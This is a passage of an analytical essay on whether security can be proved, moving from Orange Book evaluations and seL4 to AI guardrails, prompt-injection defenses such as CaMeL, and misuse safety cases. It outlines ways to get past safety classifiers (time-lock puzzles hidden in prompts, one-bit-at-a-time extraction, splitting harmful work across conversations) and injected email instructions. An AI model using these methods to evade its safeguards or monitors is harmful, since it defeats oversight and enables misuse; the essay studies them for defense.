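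Clark Weissman, who invented the flaw hypothesis method, wrote a guideline for these tests in the *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (Weissman, 1995). He treated the manufacturer's evidence as a chain of reasoning from the security rules to the finished product. Testers looked for flaws in every link, mostly through thought experiments on paper. Weissman agreed with Schell that "hack and patch" was a losing strategy, but he considered penetration testing the only method that covered the whole system, including the hardware, the staff's procedures and the assumptions behind the proofs.

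A clean result therefore had a smaller and more useful role than the one the 1972 panel had rejected. Evaluators already had a model, a specification and an argument connecting them, so they no longer had to treat a clean result as the reason to believe that a system was secure. A successful attack showed that something in that argument was wrong. The specification also made results easier to score, because Weissman counted any exploitable ability it did not mention as a flaw.

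The proofs also needed checking. Most of them used a model of military security that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed at MITRE. They had proved that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if every change follows certain rules. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary system that responded to any request by lowering the classification of everything to the lowest level. He argued that the theorem held for this system even though the system protected nothing. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but it illustrated how a proof can be valid while the definition of security behind it is inadequate.

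The model also left out covert channels, in which one program signals to another through side effects such as delays. Designers found they could slow these leaks but not eliminate them. In 1979 Schell had called a kernel that precisely followed the model "penetration-proof", but this was true only of attacks the model covered.

### What the evaluations produced

Few products reached the higher classes. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) used government records to count 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998. Four were at A1, five at B3 and six at B2, while 60 were at C2 or B1. The number of different products was smaller, because some were evaluated more than once.

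In 1985, Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications computer that had grown out of Schell's canceled program, became the first system to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When the company later redesigned it for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% over B3. Honeywell decided to aim for B3 and do no more formal proof.

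Evaluations were also slow. Development of BLACKER, a set of devices for protecting a military network, began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Neumann complained that by the time evaluators finished evaluating a product, its manufacturer might be three or four versions ahead. In that case, the certificate for the old version was poor evidence about the version on sale.

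Some of the delay came from disputes over what the Orange Book meant. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people had to apply it. A draft had named an IBM product as a likely C2, but evaluators rated the product only C1. Evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 messages about the criteria on an online forum. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding design documents even for C2 products, and manufacturers hired people to write documents that their engineers did not use.

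In 1987 the government began requiring at least a C2 rating for systems that handled national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This increased the number of evaluated products and probably improved some popular ones. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective on a personal blog, credits the policy with strengthening Windows NT, on which today's Windows is based. But in 1996 Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to computers with no network connection and with their floppy disk drives disabled.

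### The canceled VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. The kernel would let several operating systems run on one machine while keeping them apart. To prevent anyone from planting a trap door, the developers kept their machine off the company's network, in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. They had a prototype running by 1984, and in late 1989 they began full trials with outside users. The trials went well. The developers had not finished the formal specification, but they were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

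Digital canceled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, attributes the decision to an insufficient market. The kernel ran on hardware that was near the end of its life, and the first version did not support Ethernet, a common way to connect office computers. It had also taken so long to build that its intended customers were replacing large shared machines with workstations. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have interfered with many foreign sales, even to NATO allies. Some people on the project thought there were enough buyers, and Lipner is not a neutral judge of his own decision, but nobody has suggested that Digital canceled the kernel because it was insecure.

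Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's costs appear to outweigh its benefits. Most major manufacturers did add the security features that C2 required, though they might have done so anyway. Commercial customers never wanted the classification labels. In an experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory, an email system built on the Bell-LaPadula model proved almost unusable.

Lipner writes that when independent researchers began exposing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than others. This is strong evidence against the lower evaluation classes, where most evaluations took place, but weak evidence against A1, because the researchers had hardly any A1 products to attack.

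### Whether high assurance worked

Schell never accepted that the approach had failed. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that the science of computer security was strong but suffered "unconscionable neglect". The next year, in *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell looked back on their attack on Multics and argued that most computers had become less secure since then. Multics had almost none of the buffer overflows that were common in newer systems. In a buffer overflow, a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Karger and Schell credited the designers' choice of programming language and hardware, which made such mistakes much harder to commit or exploit.

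They also pointed out that the kind of kernel the 1972 panel had proposed was no longer speculative. The VAX project had shown that such a kernel could support a full commercial operating system, and another A1 kernel, GEMSOS, had worked on the open internet. Manufacturers said that customers would not pay for such products, while customers said that nobody offered them. Schell ran a company that sold security products, so he had a commercial as well as a professional interest in this argument.

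Karger and Schell still called penetration tests "utterly useless" for finding a trap door with a secret trigger. Their own trap door in Multics is a partial exception. About a year after they published their report, an intensive security audit at General Motors found the trap door because it had caused an odd error, which a more careful saboteur might have avoided.

At a conference in 2013, Schell said that the methods of the 1980s had produced "bug-free software" and that a system with a high rating should never need a security patch. He gave Multics and BLACKER as examples. Former NSA employees in the audience added that the agency had run a Multics machine for several years without patching it.

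Rick Smith, a panelist who had worked on another system intended for A1, disagreed. In *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), a post on his blog Cryptosmith, he argued that such software is simply "too hard to patch". Its owners protect it by changing what is around it, using measures such as locked rooms, restricted connections and special procedures. Smith counted those changes as patches too, and thought any useful system would eventually need them because its surroundings change.

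Neither side had much evidence. Smith knew of one Multics machine that received occasional updates and another to which the NSA had added security before using it, but neither change shows that anyone had found a security flaw. A colleague had also told him that BLACKER passed its A1 evaluation but was not considered safe to deploy, which he admitted was hearsay. On the other side, running unpatched for years does not show that a machine is secure, because nobody may have looked for its flaws, or whoever found them may have kept quiet. Multics was also an odd example for Schell to choose, because it had reached only B2, and he and Karger had written that even the improved version was suitable only for a relatively benign environment.

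Schell and Smith also meant different things by a bug. Schell meant a way to break the rules that evaluators had checked, whereas Smith meant anything that forces an owner to change the system. A kernel may enforce its original rules perfectly and still need changing when those rules are no longer enough. To learn whether high assurance made systems harder to break, someone would have to compare how equally capable attackers fared against systems with high and low ratings. Neither Schell nor Smith cited such a comparison.

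### Grading the attacker

The American center evaluated only American products, so other countries created their own criteria. Manufacturers that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s governments agreed on a shared replacement, the Common Criteria. It separated a product's features from the strength of the evidence for them, which the Orange Book had tied together. A simple device could now earn a high assurance rating without the elaborate features of a military operating system. This was sensible because simple devices are the easiest to verify.

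The Common Criteria also turned penetration testing into a graded claim about attackers. Evaluators look for vulnerabilities and judge whether a product can resist someone with a stated "attack potential", on a scale that runs from basic to high. They score each possible attack on five factors:

- how long it takes
- how much expertise it requires
- how much the attacker must know about the product
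- how much access to the product the attacker needs
- what equipment the attacker needs

Evaluators add the scores, and a higher total means a more demanding attack. Breaking a device would score very low if an amateur could do it in an afternoon with ordinary tools, and near the top if it took several experts many months and required confidential design documents and custom-built equipment. A product passes at a given level if an attacker at that level could not carry out any of the attacks that would work in its intended setting.

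A claim of this kind resembles the rating on a safe, but it accounts for skill and knowledge as well as time and tools. Either rating will be too high if the evaluators overlook a quick method.

The total also hides differences between attackers. Two attacks can have the same score even if one takes months and the other requires expensive equipment, but a criminal with plenty of time and no money might manage only the first. Ratings also become outdated when someone publishes an attack.

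Customers may not be able to check how a product earned its certificate. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, 2012) described a card payment terminal that was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation but was trivial to tamper with. Criminals had already attacked it in similar ways. Murdoch and his colleagues could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and nobody would give them the certification report, although both should have been public. The case is better evidence of poor oversight than of a fault in the scoring, but a rating is of little use to buyers who cannot see what it covers.

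Lipner writes that by 2005 some of the national bodies that ran the evaluations were questioning whether the process worked. The members eventually decided that examining products in detail, with the design documents this required, had brought no benefit. They turned to narrower tests of whether specified security features worked. In 2014 the American body announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. For operating systems, the government had gone back to the kind of evidence the Orange Book had accepted for its lowest classes.

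### A proof that reached the code

In 2009 researchers in Australia achieved what the drafts of the Orange Book had proposed for class A2. Heiser and Elphinstone, of the research organization NICTA and the University of New South Wales, describe their seL4 as the first operating system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. It belongs to a family of kernels called L4, whose designers keep the kernel as small as they can and run everything else outside it. This approach took the 1972 panel's size condition much further than most designers had. The kernel has thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in a general-purpose operating system. Even so, the proof is many times longer than the program and took specialists years to complete.

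The proof shows that the kernel's source code does only what a mathematical specification allows, for every possible input and sequence of requests, including those that no tester would try. It therefore shows the absence of the errors that the specification rules out, which Dijkstra had said testing could never do.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that the compiler translated the source code faithfully, and that some unverified parts, such as the code that starts the machine, contained no mistakes. Researchers later extended the proofs to the compiled program on some processors, and to security properties such as keeping one program's data from another. The proofs still depend on the hardware working correctly, and they do not rule out every leak through timing. They also do not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, which can have flaws.

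An attacker who cannot break the verified code can therefore look for a false assumption in the proof. Penetration testers can do the same by checking whether the real hardware, configuration and staff behave as assumed. This is close to the role Weissman gave them.

### Back to testing and patching

Most software companies never adopted formal proof. They kept testing their products and fixing the flaws that people found. One reason was that evaluated systems were expensive and out of date by the time they went on sale, so even government buyers waived their security requirements and bought something newer. Low sales then kept prices high. Governments had also expected banks and other businesses to enlarge the market, but these customers had different needs. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them, and they had no system of clearances to enforce.

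Commercial software was also poorly suited to proof because it was large, its manufacturers changed it constantly, and they often had no precise statement of what "secure" should mean for it. Companies could patch software despite these problems. As more computers went online, they could send a repair to millions of customers, and they could pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw instead of paying specialists to search for years. Some ideas about building security into software survived in a cheaper form. After canceling the VAX kernel, Lipner created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which makes security work part of ordinary software development.

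None of this answered the 1972 panel's objection to penetrate and patch. Companies accepted that their products would always contain undiscovered flaws, and relied on repairing them before attackers did too much damage. A shop can often recover from a breach, but a military command cannot undo the theft of a secret. In 2002 Karger and Schell called it "unthinkable" that another thirty years would pass, to 2032, without either terrible computer disasters or the widespread adoption of the methods that manufacturers had ignored.

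## Whether guardrails can be verified instead

A safety classifier does much the same job as the reference monitor that the 1972 panel proposed. Each time a user requests something, it decides whether to allow it. The panel wanted the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for evaluators to analyze completely. A classifier comes fairly close to meeting the first two conditions, but it is too large for evaluators to analyze completely.

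### A classifier against the panel's conditions

Users of Claude or ChatGPT cannot alter the classifiers that screen their conversations, because these run on the companies' machines. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier out. Even when attackers can't alter a classifier, they can still get past it, as the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack did with Anthropic's classifiers. This is possible because a classifier bases its decision on text that the attacker may have written, whereas a reference monitor looks up a user and a file in a table that the user can't edit.

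Anthropic's first-stage probe screens all traffic. The software that sends text to the probe and acts on the result is ordinary code, which engineers could verify. A proof that this code was correct would have helped in Anthropic's first bounty, where the one apparent universal jailbreak came from a mistake in it. But even perfect code isn't enough when a user spreads a harmful project over many conversations or accounts. A monitor can enforce a rule about who may open which file by checking one access at a time, but checking one answer at a time can miss a series of harmless-looking answers that add up to a harmful one.

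The kernel MITRE built in 1974 had about 1,000 instructions. A classifier is a neural network, often a language model itself, with millions or billions of parameters learned in training rather than chosen by engineers. Anthropic's probe is much smaller, but it reads the internal activations of the model it guards, so a proof about the probe's decisions would have to cover that model too.

If someone built a classifier small enough to analyze, the evaluators would still need a statement to prove about it.

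### What the specification would say

A computer can enforce the military rule that no secret file reaches an uncleared user by comparing the file's label with the user's clearance. It doesn't have to understand the file, because an official has already read it and made the hard judgment of whether it is secret. If the official was wrong, the proof that the computer enforces the rule still holds, but the computer protects the wrong files.

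A language model writes a new answer to each request, so no official can label the answers in advance. The classifier has to label each one in the official's place.

Harm also depends on facts that the text doesn't contain, such as whether an authorized tester or a criminal is asking for an exploit. If the two send identical requests, a guardrail that reads only the conversation has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Better training cannot fix this. The right response to a request also changes over time, as it did for Log4Shell once every scanner could detect the flaw.

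Developers can supply some of the missing information by vetting users. When they vet a security professional and loosen the guardrails on that person's account, they record the user's purpose as a label, much like a security clearance. Engineers could then prove that only vetted accounts receive answers that the classifier marks as exploit development, but the proof would not show that the classifier marks answers correctly.

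Another option is to write exact rules about the text itself, such as a ban on a fixed list of words. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues call these rules syntactic in *LLM Censorship* (2023). A computer can enforce them with certainty, but a text can obey all of them and still carry a forbidden meaning. In the strictest version, the developer approves every possible prompt and answer in advance. The model then works as a large lookup table, which leaves little reason to use a language model.

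### Theorems about filters

Several researchers have proved that perfect filters are impossible. Each proof rests on assumptions that real guardrails only partly meet.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behavior is permitted. A guardrail that tries to recognize malicious code by what the code would do therefore cannot be right about every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem, which assumes computers with unlimited memory, does not strictly apply to real ones. A guardrail can also refuse any program it is unsure about. Rice's theorem implies that some of those refusals will be mistakes, but it does not establish how many.

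Their second result applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer with any reversible transformation the user specifies, such as encryption, and that the filter is given only the answer. Any text the filter allows could then be a forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that must never let disguised content through has to block everything. Glukhov and colleagues thought that 2023 models might not follow such instructions reliably, but that a model able to run code could.

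This proof doesn't apply to a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together, because the prompt contains the user's request for the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that judging what an arbitrary set of instructions will do raises the first problem again. A conservative classifier can also block any answer it cannot read.

Their third argument is that a user can combine harmless outputs into something harmful. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that each have innocent uses, and a user could request them in separate conversations. Even a model allowed to answer only yes or no could reveal a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 3,000-character page would take 24,000 questions.

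The ransomware example works only if the user knows how to fit the parts together, which a novice may not. The yes-or-no method works only if nobody notices the 24,000 questions. A developer that keeps logs and watches accounts has a reasonable chance of catching both. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating misuse as a security problem and managing it with access controls and monitoring.

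Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that do much less computation than the model they guard. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that someone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to unlock. To unlock theirs, a computer starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by another number *n*:

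*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The puzzle's maker built *n* by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as mathematicians know, has to do the squarings one after another. The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to unlock the request, but the filter doesn't, and it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

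The theorem shows that this works on at least one model. Ball and colleagues built that model to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds. They admit that its behavior is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks before, including a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum.

Even with such a model, a classifier that reads the answer would provide a second chance to catch misuse after the model had decoded the request. The theorem also covers only filters that work from outside the model. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so it could in principle detect the request once the model has decoded it. The result is therefore a reason to build guardrails that monitor the model's internal activity.

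In a variant of the proof, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the filter fails even if it has far more computing power than the model. The key is like the trap door that the Air Force team planted in Multics, and this variant matters if someone may have tampered with the model's training.

Ball and colleagues also prove that filtering answers can be impossible, even for a filter stronger than the model. The proof assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognize, because it depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer that takes too long to solve. A criminal couldn't solve the puzzle either, so the proof fits advice with unforeseeable consequences better than instructions for a weapon, which a criminal has to understand to use. Ball and colleagues note that a filter for answers is easy to build wherever harm is easy to recognize.

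These theorems refute the claim that no jailbreak exists. A developer can accept all of them and still make the weaker claim that a novice could not find a universal jailbreak within a month, because none of them establishes how much effort an attack takes.

### Certificates for small changes

Researchers can sometimes prove that no change of a specified kind to a prompt will alter a filter's decision. This kind of proof, called certified robustness, doesn't require a definition of harm because it only compares the filter's decisions on two versions of the same prompt. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues applied the idea to harmful prompts in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Automated attacks at the time often worked by adding a string of nonsense to the end of a request.

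Their method, erase-and-check, removes the last word fragment of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit. It runs a filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the limit is 20 and the attacker added no more than 20 fragments to the end of a request, one of the versions is the original request. So the method blocks the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original request.

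With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, a prompt can have 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings of 20 fragments, and 21 checks cover all of them. Dijkstra recommended reasoning from structure in this way instead of testing samples. But the number of checks rises sharply when the attacker has more freedom. If the 20 extra fragments could be anywhere in a prompt of 120, the method would have to check more than 10²² versions.

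The certificate doesn't cover rewording, translation or an invented context, which are harder to define exactly and which attackers use all the time. The filter's mistakes about the original request also carry over, and each extra check is another chance to block a harmless prompt. SmoothLLM, a related method from later in 2023, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. This needs fewer checks, but its guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once enough characters change. That assumption was fair for nonsense strings, but a persuasive request in plain English still works with a few typing errors.

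### Limiting what an agent can do

Proof has been more successful against prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent reads. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Ilia Shumailov, one of its designers, also co-wrote the 2023 paper that called for treating filtering as a security problem.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

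1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To get the address, it calls a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the email but has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted source. Anything computed from the address inherits the tag.
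4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

An instruction hidden in the email may fool the quarantined model completely. But the program has no step for forwarding the user's other mail, for example, and the model that reads the email cannot add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Outside data can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, but it cannot create new ones. The attacker could still try to substitute a false address for Bob's, which the tags and policies are meant to prevent. A simpler two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 was vulnerable to this substitution.

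CaMeL can offer a guarantee without anyone having to define harm because its rules, like the military's labels, concern where data came from and where it is going. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a similar approach, judging an agent by comparing it with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text.

Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the value of such a guarantee. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran 105 standard attacks against CaMeL and against their own system, ELBA. Every model they tried resisted all the attacks, even with the security policies turned off. They then changed ELBA so that any part of the agent that read an injected instruction would follow it. With Claude Opus 4.7, 310 of 735 attacks succeeded when the policies were off, and none succeeded when they were on.

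This second test avoids the main weakness of red teaming. The testers assumed that the attacker already had a working jailbreak, so the result depends much less on how good the testers were at finding one. It still depends on the policy, and Zhou and colleagues claim only that ELBA misses no violations of the policy it enforces.

### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's interpreter is software, so it can contain mistakes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two ways for secrets to escape its tracking. In one, a secret determines whether the program skips a step, and the interpreter fails to tag a value that the skipped step would have changed. Computer scientists described this kind of leak decades ago. In the other, code outside the interpreter lets the program retry after a blocked action, so an attacker could learn a secret one bit per attempt. CaMeL's designers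 had not proved that their tracking was complete, and they called formal proof an important next step.

Garby and colleagues took that step for their own system. They wrote the interpreter in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by computer, and proved that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results except where the program explicitly allows it. The theorem covers the same code that calls the model, much as the seL4 proof covered the kernel's code. In tests on banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They reported both a theorem and a test because a theorem about data flow does not determine what a benchmark will count as a successful attack.

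A guarantee that holds for one agent may also fail when several are connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its instructions to another, which trusted the text and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents has this weakness if one of them reads untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0% with the repair. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks with no protection. Its test result matched the repaired system's, but only the repaired system has an argument about attacks outside the test.

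### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data, which makes some tasks difficult and others impossible. For example, it can't plan for "do what the email asks" without reading the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including CaMeL co-author Shumailov, tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance and operations tasks with no security policies turned on. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

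Policies reduce task completion even more. Garby and colleagues found that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Slack tasks, ELBA completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL without policies and roughly twice as many with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The ELBA and SecureClaw comparisons come from researchers with rival designs, who may not have got the best out of CaMeL. Still, the results all suggest that strict policies block a lot of legitimate work.

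Newer designs try to recover some of it. ELBA lets an agent read untrusted data and then continue with fewer privileges. *Trident* (2026) lets a planner learn from untrusted text only through answers with a limited range of values, and keeps a running total of the text's influence. A reference monitor checks every output of Trident's three models, and Lean has checked the proofs of Trident's guarantees.

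Someone also has to write the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, along with the risk that users asked for approval too often will click yes without reading. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says even he has trouble thinking through such policies.

Even a perfect policy about an agent's actions doesn't cover what the agent says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a system similar to CaMeL, gives the example of a hidden instruction that makes a travel assistant praise a particular hotel. The system labels the text as coming from an untrusted source but doesn't stop it, because the agent takes no forbidden action.

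The most important gap for guardrails is that CaMeL treats the user as trusted. It protects an honest user from a malicious email, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If a criminal asks for an exploit, the request counts as trusted, and the harm lies in the text of the answer. A developer could borrow part of the idea by letting an agent attack only computers whose owners have agreed to a test. Engineers could prove that the agent followed this rule, but the user could still copy the agent's code and run it elsewhere.

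### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending proof from software to an AI system's effects on the world. It calls for a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a violation. The world model may leave out details that don't matter to the specification, but its simplifications should err on the side of caution.

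Two critics doubted that this would work. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal hadn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". Someone would still have to show that the world model matched the world, and he thought the time would be better spent working out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that people should be extremely skeptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

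Moving a problem can still be useful when the new problem is easier. For a power grid, an engineer can write down acceptable voltages and use well-tested physics as the world model. Checking the physical assumptions is easier than testing everything the controller might do. For a chatbot's answer about a virus, the world model would have to describe what the reader already knows, what they intend, and what they could accomplish with the answer. Nobody has such a model, so the critics have the better argument about the misuse of language models.

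Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a project under Dalrymple to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the project, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The project has turned to making verification tools and hardening important software.

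### Cheaper proofs

The project also changed because AI improved faster than its founders expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency canceled a plan to fund specialized AI for writing proofs and models because it expected general-purpose AI to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration.

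When the Orange Book was written, one of the main obstacles to verification was how slowly specialists verified code. Quick, inexpensive proofs would remove that obstacle. An AI model can now write the proof and a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the model or read its work. Dalrymple points out that this makes cheating harder than with ordinary tests, because the proof has to cover every case. If proofs are quick and inexpensive enough, developers can also redo them whenever the software changes, instead of waiting years for a certificate that describes an old version.

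For guardrails, verification is most likely to help with the ordinary programs around the model. Developers could prove that every answer passes through the classifier, that a flagged answer never reaches the user, that only vetted accounts get looser restrictions, and that an agent cannot leave its sandbox. These proofs would be useful because attackers exploit mistakes in such code, but they would not show that the classifier flags the right answers.

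As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification account for more of the remaining risk. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the project is funding tools to help people examine both. Proofs cannot establish which risks are acceptable, and the project also aims to find ways for the people affected to deliberate about this.

AI models can help here too, by proposing definitions of harmful assistance and searching for requests that each definition handles badly, though a person still has to judge whether it has. This search is a kind of red teaming, directed at the specification instead of the model. As with red teaming a model, failing to find more bad cases doesn't show that none remain.

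## Red teaming as one part of a safety case

Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power often have to decide whether a system is safe enough when no single test or proof can settle the question. They set out their reasons in a safety case, which a British defence standard defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment" (quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

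In a safety case, a developer makes a claim, presents evidence, and explains why the evidence supports it. For example, a developer might claim that its model does little to help a novice build a biological weapon, and offer as evidence that skilled red-teamers needed 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak. That evidence supports the claim only if novices are less skilled than the red-teamers, would give up before 200 hours, and could not get the jailbreak from someone else. Once the developer writes down these assumptions, a critic can challenge each one separately.

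The Google paper distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model could not give dangerous help even without guardrails. A control case is an argument that the model could give such help but its guardrails prevent it, so this kind of case needs evidence from red teams.

### From hours of jailbreaking to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary developer. The case concerns a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

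Specialists in the threat first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get those answers from the guarded model, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled against the hours spent. When a red-teamer's account would have been banned, the developer tells them but leaves the account open, so that they don't lose time for finding jailbreaks. It then adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team estimates, to the hours spent.

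These curves show how much time the guardrails add to an attacker's project. Suppose a novice using the unguarded model would have a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If the guardrails add 60 days of jailbreaking, the same novice reaches 10% only on day 90, and many novices will have given up by then. The expected harm per year is:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers keep trying. Guardrails lower *p*(*t*), so attackers need more time to reach the same chance of success. The developer calculates the harm with the guarded model, subtracts the harm expected if it released no model, and releases the model only if the difference is below a threshold.

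Red-teamers keep attacking after the release. They also search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a criminal would. If the estimated harm is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the guardrails or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. That delay depends on the example inputs, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary, as they acknowledge. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, though a well-publicized one might attract more attackers.

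### The estimate a red team cannot supply

Red-teamers can measure a delay, but a delay prevents harm only if attackers give up. The benefit of the guardrails therefore depends most on how long attackers persist. Suppose the guardrails add 60 days, and the same fraction of the remaining novices gives up each day. The delay stops 86% of those who would otherwise have finished if novices last 30 days on average, but only 18% if they last 300 days, and the red team would have reported the same result in both cases.

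The developer gets the persistence estimate by surveying threat specialists. They have little to base it on, because very few people have tried to build such weapons and nobody can test the estimate by experiment. The same specialists estimate the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If either number is ten times too low, so is the estimated harm.

In the finished safety case, expert assessment is the only evidence for several claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the specialists' estimates are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is more useful than none. The calculation makes its guesses visible, whereas a developer that reports only red-teaming hours still relies on a guess about persistence that readers cannot see or dispute.

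### What Anthropic inferred from its tests

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, describes a less mathematical procedure. A developer states what its guardrails must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the guardrails, and gathers evidence that they work. It then plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence, and it sees value in publishing the justification with sensitive details removed. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that developers still need to know what to measure and what threshold to set. It offers the example safety case, which three AISI staff helped write, as one answer.

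Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* is a real argument of this kind. The company published it in May 2025, when it introduced stricter guardrails against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy called for red teaming that "demonstrates" that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. Anthropic did not think anyone could confidently quantify the risk, so it aimed to place significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm.

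Much of its evidence came from the public demo in February 2025, in which four of 339 participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. It inferred that finding a universal jailbreak takes substantial effort from skilled people.

Fifty hours would hardly deter someone who expected to spend months on a weapon, so the argument depends more on the skill required. Only four people succeeded, which suggests that the task was hard. But participants averaged only about 11 hours each, and many of those who failed may have quit long before reaching the limit of their ability.

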